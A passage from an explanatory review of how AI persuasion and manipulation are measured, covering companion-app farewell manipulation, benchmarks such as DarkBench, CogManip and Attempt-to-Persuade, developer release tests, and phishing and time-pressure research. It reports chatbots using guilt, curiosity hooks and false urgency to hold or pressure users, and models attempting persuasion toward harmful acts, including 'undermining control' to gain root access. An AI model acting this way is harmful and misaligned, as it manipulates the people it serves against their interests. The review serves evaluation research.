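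This result doesn't show that fear is ineffective, because the model selected each cue during the conversation, with the earlier messages as input. If it used fear when someone resisted its other arguments, fear would appear most often in conversations where persuasion was already failing.

In a hypothetical set of 200 conversations, half are with people who are easy to persuade and half are with stubborn people. A frightening message raises everyone's chance of changing their mind by 10 percentage points, from 60 to 70 per cent for the easily persuaded and from 10 to 20 per cent for the stubborn. The model sends this message to 80 of the stubborn people and 20 of the easily persuaded ones.

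Among the 100 people who receive a frightening message, 16 stubborn people and 14 easily persuaded ones change their minds, for a total of 30. Among the 100 who do not receive it, 2 stubborn people and 48 easily persuaded ones change their minds, for a total of 50. The message makes both kinds of people more likely to change their minds, but the totals suggest the opposite because the group that receives it has more stubborn people.

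A cue can also look effective when it does nothing, as when a model disparages outsiders mainly after the participant has begun to agree. Long conversations cause a similar problem, because they give the model more chances to use any cue and more time to persuade by other means.

A researcher can remove the problem by randomly choosing which conversations will contain the cue. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues did this with whole strategies, so their comparison of facts with planning is evidence of cause and effect. An experimenter could also write the same deadline into a randomly chosen half of the conversations, rather than wait for a model to use false urgency on its own.

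### Clicking a link and running code

Earlier evaluations also tested simple compliance. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, listed studies of whether the models could persuade or deceive people in one-to-one conversation. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested whether a chatbot could get the person it was talking with to click a link or run computer code. An attacker might want a victim to do either, and neither requires a change of opinion.

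Developers had therefore already thought of measuring compliance. But Google DeepMind based its published manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro on the methods of Akbulut and colleagues, who set no link or code task and do not cite the 2024 tests. The evidence for the company's exploratory manipulation threshold comes instead from the petitions, donations and purchases in their study.

An advantage of the newer tasks is that giving up part of a bonus costs the participant money. A participant in a paid study may click a link because nothing in the study seems dangerous, so a high click rate could reflect trust in the researchers more than the chatbot's skill. But clicking a link is a better match for phishing than a considered donation is, because it is a single act that a person can do without thinking. The two kinds of task measure different things, and a developer could run both.

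Google DeepMind plans to extend its tests to audio, video and images, and to the ability of models to act on their own, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). Audio would bring the tests closer to telephone fraud. King also cautioned that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. This applies to clicks as much as to donations.

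### Pressure at the moment of leaving

In the petition study and the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the AI usually had several replies to influence people. AI companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, can apply pressure in a single reply. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

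The researchers first checked that people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11 to 23 per cent contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. A farewell lets the app detect that the user is about to leave, and companies that earn money from advertising or subscriptions have a reason to try to keep the user there.

They then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged that 37.4 per cent of replies to the goodbye across five of the apps contained emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. This part of the study measures the propensity to manipulate in products that people use, though with a simulated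 user.

To measure how well manipulative replies work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes. Each person then sent a farewell and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps. They could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them extra for staying but did not tell them so beforehand.

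| Reply to the farewell | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that there is something more to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five replies kept people longer than the polite one. The most effective, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept them about six times as long. The replies were assigned at random, so a single sentence caused the difference in how long people stayed.

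Many people stayed while still intending to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which a participant wrote back after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were going. Some people answered politely even when the chatbot had pretended to hold them back, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening. A fraud victim may likewise comply in part without a change of intention.

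Participants' later ratings suggest that curiosity and anger kept them in the conversation. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and angry people wrote back to object. Enjoyment and guilt did not detectably contribute. The researchers did not assign these feelings at random, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

Recognising manipulation seems to offer some protection against it. In an abstract for an August 2026 talk in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, a Harvard webinar series, De Freitas reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat if they perceive an intention to manipulate. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated an imaginary app. Those who read that the chatbot needed the user, or had grabbed the user's arm, were much more inclined to quit the app than those who read a neutral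 goodbye. The "one more thing" message did not have this effect, so a company that watched only for complaints and cancellations could miss the tactic that works best.

In the experiment most relevant to the argument about time, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The longer chat had no detectable effect on how long the "one more thing" message then kept people, which fits the view that some tactics need no long build-up. The researchers note that guilt might still work better after a much longer or more intimate relationship, which they did not test.

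These experiments still differ from a ten-minute fraud in important ways. People give up very little by staying for another minute. The researchers scripted the chatbot's replies, so the results show the power of a tactic, not the skill of a model. The replies were also designed to delay people, while a fraudster tries to hurry them. A fraudster on the telephone can use both tactics, because a victim who stays on the line cannot ring her bank.

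## Automated benchmarks and developers' release tests

Experiments with thousands of volunteers are slow and expensive, and some kinds of persuasion are too harmful to try on anyone. Researchers therefore also use automated benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases that they can run on any model without human targets. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that its benchmark takes about ten minutes to run on a commercial model. The drawback of such tests is that they involve no one with anything real at stake, such as savings.

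### How a test without people works

In the simplest design, researchers send the model a scripted prompt and record its single reply. In a more elaborate design, a second AI model plays a person with a written personality and a problem, and chats with the tested model for several turns. Another model then labels the tactics it finds, using the researchers' definitions. The researchers usually compare some of these labels with those of human readers.

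This procedure measures propensity, because manipulative tactics are visible in what a model writes. It can't reliably measure efficacy, because how often a simulated user gives in depends on its instructions and training, and a person might give in more or less often.

Deadlines are especially hard to simulate. A language model playing a bank customer doesn't experience time passing between messages, so "you have ten minutes" gives it text to respond to but puts it under no time pressure. Researchers could instruct it to act hurried, but the result would reflect their own assumptions about how hurried people behave.

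### Dark patterns in a single reply

Dark patterns are design tricks that steer people against their own intentions, often for profit. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chatbots use them. It has 660 prompts in six categories, some written by the researchers and the rest generated by language models. Fourteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, each gave one reply per prompt, and three judge models labelled the replies.

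On average, 48 per cent of replies contained a dark pattern. The rate was 79 per cent for "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text the user wanted summarised or rephrased, and 13 per cent for dishonestly reinforcing the user's views. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so they are probably much less common in ordinary conversations.

None of DarkBench's six categories is urgency or scarcity. The researchers derived the categories mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions. These companies want users to stay, so one category covers attempts to make users feel that the chatbot is a friend. An extended version, *DarkBench+*, has 24 subcategories, 2,088 test prompts in Chinese and English, and results for nearly 40 models.

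### Fifteen tactics in four turns

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) do include false urgency in their benchmark, *CogManip*. They ran each of 13 models through 1,000 scenarios in which a user wants advice, for example on a purchase or a career. GPT-4o played the user for four turns. The tested model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and wrote private notes on its strategy before each reply. A judge model read the notes and replies and scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10.

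Four models had average totals above 30 out of 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower despite similar general ability, so a capable model isn't necessarily manipulative.

Yue and colleagues define false urgency as groundless panic about time limits, scarcity or missed opportunities. Its average score was below 1 out of 10, even though the judge was told to give points for the faintest planned tactic. As with the policy chats of Akbulut and colleagues, the topics may explain the low score, since a career choice offers little excuse for a ten-minute deadline. In one sample scenario, a shopper sees a limited-time offer on a smartwatch, but the pressure comes from the shop's website, not the AI.

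The judge also rated the simulated user's resistance, meaning how well it kept its independent judgement, from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged the scores for each model in each of five subject areas, which gave 65 data points. False urgency correlated with lower resistance across these points (r = −0.59). Each extra point of false urgency was associated with a drop of 0.037 in resistance, and each extra point of faked authority with a drop of 0.126. The man who claims to be from the woman's bank uses both tactics.

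These figures are weak evidence about real victims. The researchers had told the simulated user to waver with a probability of 30 to 60 per cent whenever the AI targeted its weaknesses, so these instructions produced part of the effect. The same judge also scored tactics and resistance together, so an overall judgement that a conversation was manipulative may have affected both scores. The judge's total scores correlated with those of human annotators at 0.46, so the two sets shared only about a fifth of their variation.

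### Whether a model will try

Kowal and colleagues score only whether a model attempts persuasion, so they don't have to simulate a change of mind. Their Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation has 600 topics, from harmless opinions about cake to kidnapping and torture. They instruct the tested model to convince a user of a statement, and GPT-4o plays the user, who disagrees. After each of three rounds, an evaluator model labels whether the tested model's message attempts persuasion, and another model identifies refusals.

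The evaluator agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84 per cent of a sample of messages. But it could not make fine distinctions in persuasive strength, and on a 100-level scale it picked the intended level only about 2 per cent of the time.

On the 100 most harmful topics, GPT-4o attempted persuasion 59 times. When asked directly for help with the same acts, it refused all 100 requests. A developer who tests only direct requests could therefore miss a model that won't explain how to commit a crime but will try to persuade someone else to commit one.

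In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated their test with newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10 per cent of the most harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on almost all of them. Gemini's rate depended heavily on how much it was set to reason before answering, at about 90 per cent on the low setting and 25 per cent on the high setting.

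This design is the most useful for studying misuse by fraudsters, because a fraudster first needs a model that will cooperate. But none of its six topic categories is fraud. The closest is "undermining control", for which *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "You should grant me root access to the system". Root access is full control of a computer, which a social engineer might well want. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 per cent of the time on this category and on conspiracy theories, so their near-zero rates of attempting persuasion on extreme topics do not show that they would refuse to help with a fraud.

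The researchers also tried ten-turn conversations but settled on three rounds because attempts became less frequent as the discussions drifted off the subject or turned into flattery.

### Simulated victims who can say yes

A few automated tests measure compliance. Kowal and colleagues mention two from OpenAI: MakeMePay, in which one model tries to get another to donate money, and MakeMeSay, in which it tries to get the other to say a particular word. In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had leading models compete in a game in which one player tries to extract money from the other over several turns. Asking in small steps worked better than making one large request. Players who tried to verify claims defended their money better than players who simply refused.

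If people behave similarly, the bank caller's deadline is well chosen, because it leaves the woman no time to check. But the advantage of small steps suggests that longer contact is more effective. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), a small study with simulated users, also supports longer contact. The users accepted a malicious assistant's recommendation in 15 per cent of scenarios without any back-and-forth, and in 36 per cent after one further exchange. However, using simulated users with no reason to hurry favours the slow approach, so neither study shows that it works better than pressure.

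*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in which the target could accept or reject a request at any point. The tasks included financial scams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the harmful tasks but used many unethical tactics in those it took on, so refusal and restraint need separate tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rated how persuasive each model was, from 1 to 5, and gave its own conversations the highest average, 3.78. That may reflect skill, a preference for its own style, or both.

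Liu and colleagues studied time pressure on the persuader. When they told GPT-4o that it faced pressures such as a time limit or a penalty for failure, its average score for unethical tactics rose from 0.24 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, even though the aim of the conversation was harmless. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) similarly put 24 models under pressure in 904 scenarios, for example by giving them conflicting instructions. Such tests can show whether a model behaves worse under pressure, but not whether it can exploit a hurried person.

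### Tactic labels compared with real changes of belief

If counts of manipulative tactics predicted how much people change their minds, developers could use them as an easy measure of efficacy. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with PUPPET, a collection of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and UK. Participants discussed everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, for 5 to 10 turns. In some groups, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use tactics drawn at random from a list that included scarcity. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

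The researchers then scored the conversations with automated methods from earlier benchmarks. Only one of the nine scores, an overall persuasiveness rating developed by Liu and colleagues, correlated detectably with the size of the change in belief, and the correlation was weak (0.14). A label for whether the AI had used any unethical strategy had a correlation of −0.02.

Shen and colleagues also gave four language models the transcripts and the participants' first ratings, and had them predict the second ratings. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, which is clearly better than chance, but the predictions were still poor. The best model was typically wrong by 20 points, while someone who always guessed the average change would typically be wrong by about 22, the standard deviation of the real changes.

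The result is consistent with Akbulut and colleagues' finding that extra manipulative cues did not detectably change what people did. A benchmark that counts tactics can show which models need more safety training, but it cannot replace measuring whether the tactics work. Shen and colleagues measured only beliefs, so tactic labels might still predict clicks or payments better than they predict changes in belief.

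### Rankings that change with the task

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) examines whether a model that manipulates little in one test also manipulates little in others. The researchers ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one setting, two models bargain over 100 tokens and can lie about how much the tokens are worth to them. In another, a model selling a product, sometimes a defective one, answers a buyer's five scripted questions. The researchers calculated the scores with fixed rules instead of a judge model. In the bargaining game, for example, a lie is an overstatement of more than 10 per cent.

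For each of the first five settings, they ranked the models by how much they manipulated when their instructions permitted it. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in two settings. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. The average over the ten pairs of settings was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling.

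Six models are too few for a single pair of rankings to show much. If two rankings of six models were unrelated, ρ would still vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The average of ten pairs varies less, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The result is therefore evidence against a strong common ranking but is compatible with a weak one.

The settings also measure different things, which would lower the correlations even if each model had a stable character. In a game about a shared fund, the score measures how little a model contributes, which is selfish but doesn't require deception. In the debate, the score depends on whether a panel of other models changes its position, which is closer to measuring efficacy. Two tests of pressured persuasion might agree much better than these five settings did.

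A developer cannot assume that a model with a good record in advice chats would behave well as a telephone caller. Similarly, King reports that in Google DeepMind's experiments with people, efficacy in one subject area did not predict efficacy in another.

### Turns, urgency and deadlines compared

The table compares the designs. "Not stated" means that the researchers do not mention the feature in their description of the test.

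| Benchmark | Who speaks to whom | Length | Is urgency a listed tactic? | Must the target decide by a deadline? | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench, Kran and colleagues | Scripted user to tested model | One prompt and one reply | No | No separate target | Presence of six dark patterns |
| CogManip, Yue and colleagues | Tested model to simulated user | 4 turns | Yes | Not stated | Strength of 15 tactics; user's resistance |
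| Attempt-to-Persuade, Kowal and colleagues | Tested model to simulated user | 3 rounds | No | Not stated | Attempt, no attempt or refusal |
| PUPPET, Shen and colleagues | GPT-4o to real people | 5–10 turns | Yes, with scarcity | Not stated | Change of belief |
| Six settings, Zaman and colleagues | Tested model to other models, a scripted buyer or an email inbox | 2–8 rounds, 5 questions or 20 emails | Not stated | Not stated | Lies, misleading answers and other acts, depending on the setting |

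The complaint that evaluations reward sustained argument mostly does not apply to these benchmarks, since most of the conversations are short and several of the scores do not measure argument. The complaint about decision time does apply, because even where researchers list urgency as a tactic, they do not describe a target who loses something by taking too long.

### What developers test before release

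Google DeepMind bases its manipulation results on experiments with people. According to Kowal and colleagues (2026), the company's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model was more prone to manipulate than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective at it.

Kowal and colleagues dispute the reassuring half of this result. On one measure, the odds that people switched sides were more than twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the increase was not statistically significant. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely more effective and that the test had too few participants to prove it. The doubling is the best single estimate, but the data are also consistent with no increase.

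Suppose 20 per cent of people switch sides after talking with the old model, and the new model doubles the odds of switching from 0.25 to 0.5, so that a third of people switch. The developer would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. With far fewer, the test is likely to find "no significant increase" even when the danger has grown.

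Google DeepMind studies manipulation separately from whether a model refuses forbidden requests. King notes that the company tests safeguards on topics such as terrorism and child safety outside its manipulation research. A model can therefore stay below the manipulation threshold and still agree to almost every harmful request in the Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation.

Until April 2025, OpenAI treated persuasion as one of the main risks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for assessing severe dangers from new models. It then removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories and said it would deal with the risk through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the revised framework, a high score for persuasion would not by itself trigger the safeguards that a high score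 for biological or cyber risk would.

Anthropic took a similar position in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for severe risks. The company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered persuasion too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Earlier that year, its researchers had measured persuasion by having people read arguments written by its models, without conversation or time pressure.

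### Where fraud fits

All three companies forbid fraud in their usage policies, which they enforce mainly by training models to refuse, watching for abuse and closing the accounts of people they catch. Release thresholds for cybersecurity concern attacks on computer systems more than deception of the systems' owners, although a phishing message may be the first step in such an attack. Persuasion tests could cover fraud, but Gemini's manipulation tests concern policy, investment and health advice.

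This arrangement makes some sense because a company can watch how criminals use its model and respond within days, whereas before release it can only anticipate what they might try. But monitoring works only while the model runs on the company's own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy privately, and the developer has no account to close. Testing for fraud before release therefore matters much more for these models.

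### European rules

The EU's AI Act is more relevant to hurried fraud than most of the benchmarks are, because Article 5 concerns people's decisions. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that distort behaviour harmfully by exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

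Article 5 sets no minimum length of contact, so a single deceptive message could qualify if the harm was significant. The only mention of time is in the Act's introductory notes, which say that harm may build up gradually.

The voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI treats manipulation as a systemic risk when it targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The code emphasizes multi-turn interactions, but it does not exclude single messages, and two people can exchange five texts in a minute. The number of victims is a bigger obstacle to covering short, high-pressure persuasion, as it is under Google DeepMind's framework. A single fraud would not meet the code's description, but a model that could make the same call to a hundred thousand people might.

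## What changes when people have less or more time to decide

Whether pressure persuades people by different means from argument depends on how they think when they are short of time. Psychologists have two main accounts of this, which differ on whether the best arguer would still be the most persuasive if the other person had only ten minutes to decide.

### A time limit, a claimed deadline and a shortage

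A real time limit reduces the time people have to decide, as when an experimenter's software removes an email from the screen after seven seconds. A claimed deadline, such as the bank caller's ten minutes, is only a statement that time is limited. A scarcity cue such as "only three left" can hurry people because somebody else may take the last one, but it can also make the item look more valuable, even to someone in no hurry.

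Researchers often treat time pressure and scarcity as one thing. Rajagulasingam and Taylor (2021), in *The roles of self-control, need for cognition, impulsivity and viewing time*, call time pressure a form of scarcity. *Dark patterns in online shopping*, an article on impulse buying, groups low-stock messages with countdown timers.

People facing a false deadline still have time to check a message, so the fraudster first has to make them believe the deadline is real. An experiment that imposes a real limit, leaving no time to check, shows how well people judge once they are hurrying, but not how a fraudster gets them to hurry.

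### Two routes to a decision

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, which describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people weigh the arguments, while on the peripheral route they rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. People take the central route only if they are both motivated and able to think the matter through, and their ability depends partly on having enough time.

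Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the idea in 1981 by presenting students with a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Some students heard that the exam might begin the next year, and others that it might begin in ten years, after they had left. The first group responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, and the second mainly to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class. The experiment varied motivation, so applying its result to a lack of time extends the theory.

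The heuristic-systematic model, which Shelly Chaiken began to develop in 1980, adds a stopping rule, under which people think until they are as confident as they want to be. That level of confidence is called the sufficiency threshold. The woman on the phone has a lot to lose, so she wants to be very sure, but the caller's deadline stops her thinking before she is. The model can therefore explain why someone might act on a story she still half doubts.

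In *Forest or trees*, Conway, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of theory to phishing. They describe a phishing email as creating a conflict between a fast, intuitive response (clicking) and a slower one (noticing that something is wrong). Urgency and scarcity cues strengthen the fast response, so it is more likely to reach the threshold first.

Their own experiment only partly supports this account. They had 87 people sort emails, some while also doing a second task that used up working memory. Among people without the second task, those who relied less on intuition caught more of the phishing emails. But the researchers found no link between which parts of an email people looked at and how well they caught phishing, and people who checked the sender's address did no better. They suggest that people may judge an email by its overall impression.

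### Trading accuracy for speed

Evidence-accumulation models need only one route. In these models, a person adds up evidence as it comes in and decides when the total reaches a boundary. Someone in a hurry sets a lower boundary and so decides on less evidence.

In the simplest version, there is one boundary at +A for the right answer and one at −A for the wrong answer, and the total starts at zero. The evidence favours the right answer by v per second on average, with random noise of size s. The chance of a correct decision is then

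1 / (1 + e^(−2Av/s²)),

and the average time to decide is

(A/v) × tanh(Av/s²),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. If A, v and s are all 1, the person is right 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. If the person halves A to 0.5, accuracy falls to 73 per cent and the average time to 0.23 seconds. A 70 per cent saving in time costs 15 percentage points of accuracy.

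### Where the predictions differ

Both kinds of theory predict more mistakes under time pressure, so counting mistakes alone can't distinguish them. The table compares their more specific predictions, and the last row applies those predictions to AI models.

| When time is short | Two-route theories | Simple evidence accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a strong argument | Shrinks | Shrinks |
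| Effect of a cue such as authority | Grows | Shrinks |
| Where the extra mistakes occur | Mostly in messages whose appearance misleads | In genuine and fake messages alike |
| Ranking of models by persuasiveness | May change | Mostly stays the same, with smaller gaps |

The second column supports the criticism of today's tests. If hurried people stop weighing arguments and respond to authority, a model's skill at argument is weak evidence of its skill at fraud. On the other account, hurried people respond less reliably to everything, so an opinion test would still rank models by their skill at fraud roughly correctly.

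The two accounts are harder to separate if the woman expects callers to be who they say they are, because her running total then starts partway towards "genuine". When she lowers her boundaries, that head start is a larger share of the distance to "genuine", so she becomes more trusting as well as less accurate. An experimenter who saw only the extra trust might wrongly attribute it to a second route.

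### Spotting phishing against the clock

Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 university students and staff to judge 36 emails, half of them phishing. One randomly chosen group had five minutes for the whole task, about eight seconds per email. The rest worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes. The three most accurate people could win cash prizes.

The researchers scored each person with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a measure of how well someone tells two things apart:

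d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of phishing emails the person catches, F is the share of genuine emails the person wrongly calls phishing, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A person who guesses scores 0. A person who calls every email phishing also scores 0, after the usual small correction for shares of 0 and 100 per cent. An earlier experiment on hurried judgement, by Yan and Gozu, used only phishing emails, so a participant who distrusted everything would have appeared highly accurate.

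The hurried group averaged 1.00 and the unhurried group 1.19. For someone who favours neither answer, those scores correspond to about 69 and 72 per cent correct, so a hurried person would make roughly one more mistake in 36 emails. The difference was statistically significant but small, and Jones and colleagues caution that a tighter time limit might have a different effect.

The study's emails could have helped decide between the theories. On average, participants mistook two genuine but badly formatted emails for fakes, and judged three particular phishing emails genuine, all of which copied the logos and layout of FedEx, Amazon or PayPal. Two-route theories predict that hurry harms judgement most on emails like these five. But Jones and colleagues reported the effect of time only for all 36 emails together, so the study doesn't test this prediction.

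Other studies mostly agree that less time makes people worse at spotting fakes. For a student thesis, *The Individual Differences in Cue Utilisation, Decision Making, and Time Pressure*, Valenzuela (2021) gave 200 psychology students either 7 or 15 seconds for each of 60 emails, 10 of which were phishing. The students with more time detected phishing better. *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails* (Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 191 participants each, in which people under less time pressure were again better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones. Valenzuela worked on both projects, so the two results are not fully independent evidence.

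Sturman and colleagues also measured response bias, a person's general tendency to call emails phishing, and found that it depended on how many suspicious features the emails had. Evidence accumulation predicts lower sensitivity under pressure, but two-route theories also allow for it.

*How to avoid falling victim to an online scam*, an article in The Conversation, describes research in which people who had about 10 seconds per page were worse at telling fake web pages from real ones than people who had about 20. The two time limits came from separate experiments with different participants, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. Rothert (2023), in a student thesis on how people manage email, did not find an effect of time constraints.

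Rajagulasingam and Taylor gave 122 students up to 14 seconds for each of 32 emails and recorded how long they looked. Students who looked longer responded more accurately, with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.29. But the study had no group without a time limit, and careful people may both look longer and judge better. The scoring also favoured caution, since a student who answered "seek more information" to every email, genuine or phishing, would have had a perfect score.

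Workload is a different source of pressure. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, varied the number of emails and the share that were phishing. A heavy load reduced accuracy when half the emails were phishing. When phishing was rare, as it is in most inboxes, people were worse at recognising it. Detection was close to chance in all three experiments, yet participants were overconfident.

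In all these studies, the pressure came from the experimenter or the size of the task, and it applied equally to genuine and fake messages. The studies are therefore a better model of an office worker clearing an inbox before lunch than of the woman on the phone, who is being pressured by the person deceiving her.

### A warning from research on cooperation

Experiments with time limits can give badly misleading results if researchers leave out people who miss the deadline. In the best-known example, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in *Nature* in 2012 that people who had to decide within 10 seconds gave more to a common fund than people who had to wait at least that long. They concluded that cooperation is intuitive and that reflection makes people more selfish.

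In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues published a test of this result in 21 laboratories, with the method and analysis fixed in advance. About 66 per cent of the hurried group failed to decide in time, while 7.5 per cent of the group told to wait decided too soon. The hurried group gave 10.4 percentage points more when the researchers left out everyone who had broken the time rule, as the original study had done. With everyone included, the difference was practically nothing (−0.4 points).

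A made-up example shows how leaving people out can create an apparent effect. Suppose 40 per cent of people are quick deciders who give 70 per cent of their money, and the other 60 per cent are slow deciders who give 50 per cent. The deadline changes nobody's generosity, so the hurried group and the group told to wait both give 58 per cent on average. If the researchers drop the slow deciders from the hurried group, its average rises to 70. Nearly everyone in the other group manages to wait, so its average stays at 58. Time pressure then appears to raise giving by 12 percentage points, but the difference comes entirely from comparing different mixes of people.

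The same thing could happen in a fraud experiment. If suspicious participants take longer and miss the deadline, leaving them out makes pressure look more effective than it is. The phishing result from Jones and colleagues doesn't have this problem because they kept all 224 people in the comparison of d′ scores.

### Does hurry make manipulation stronger?

Two-route theories suggest that manipulative cues have more influence on people who are short of time. In *Testing for Manipulation*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues tested this directly by varying time pressure and manipulation separately.

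Their 7,430 participants in six countries first said how much money they would want for sharing personal data. Each then chose between two entertainment packages that were identical, except that the cheaper one passed the buyer's data to a third party. The researchers set the discount below the sum the person had named, so anyone who picked the cheaper package contradicted their stated preference. They paid some participants to explain their choice, which slowed them down, and rewarded others for choosing quickly.

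Some people saw a plain page, while others saw one that hid information behind three dots or one with messages that played on fear of regret. Another version added a picture chosen to suit the person's personality. The table shows how much each design increased contradictory choices, in standard deviations.

| Design | People paid to explain | People rewarded for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 0.255 | 0.118 |
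| Messages about regret | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| Messages about regret and a matched picture | 0.205 | 0.112 |

Even on the plain page, hurried people made many more contradictory choices than people who took their time, but each manipulative design added fewer contradictory choices for the hurried group. This result is closer to what evidence accumulation predicts, and it is evidence against the idea that hurry strengthens every kind of manipulation.

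The comparison has some weaknesses. Bogliacino and colleagues measured each effect against the spread of answers in its own control group, so the two columns use slightly different scales. Hiding information may also have less effect on people who had no time to read it. None of the designs used an authority cue, although two-route theories are clearest about such cues and someone posing as a bank employee depends on them most.

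A fraudster would still want to combine time pressure with manipulation, because each increased the number of bad choices. The smaller effects under time pressure make AI models harder to test. If differences between tactics shrink when people hurry, a test with time pressure needs more participants to detect them than a test without it.

### Scarcity, from cookies to data protection

Stephen Worchel, Jerry Lee and Akanbi Adewole published the classic scarcity experiment in 1975. They offered students a cookie from a jar that held either ten cookies or two. Students rated the scarce cookies as more desirable and worth more money, but not as better tasting. Ratings were highest when the researchers replaced a jar of ten with a jar of two during the session, especially if the reason was that other people wanted the cookies.

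Nobody in this experiment had to hurry. The result is about how much people value something, which is a kind of opinion, and it shows why a scarcity cue differs from a deadline.

Michael Lynn's 1991 review of the research found that scarcity tends to increase value, but only slightly on average. In 2022, Belinda Barton, Natalina Zlatevska and Harmen Oppewal combined later marketing experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They found that scarcity generally increased people's stated intention to buy, though people don't always buy what they say they will. The effect depended on the product and on whether the scarcity came from a time limit, limited supply or high demand.

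Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested a message that combined a shortage with a deadline (Strahilevitz, 2022, *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a presentation to California's privacy regulator). They offered 3,777 American adults a free month of data protection, followed by a monthly charge. Some saw a message telling them to "ACT FAST" because only three trial memberships were left and the offer would expire in 60 seconds.

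Luguri and Strahilevitz report in a 2021 journal article that the urgent message did not significantly increase the acceptance rate, while putting the price in small grey print roughly doubled it. The urgent message left people in a better mood than the plain offer did, and it seems not to have caused much anxiety. They may have taken it as good news because it opened with "Congratulations!"

The message combined a deadline with a shortage, so the experiment can't show whether either would have worked alone. The offer was also for something new that many people did not want. The bank caller threatens that the woman will lose savings she already has, so a false deadline may be much more effective in his call.

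This experiment also gives some evidence on whether people need more convincing when more money is at stake. The researchers randomly set the later monthly price at either $8.99 or $38.99. Acceptance was 19.8 per cent at the low price and 17.3 per cent at the high one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unlike the woman making a bank transfer, however, everyone in the experiment got the first month free. They could also cancel, and nearly three-quarters thought they were at least somewhat likely to do so.

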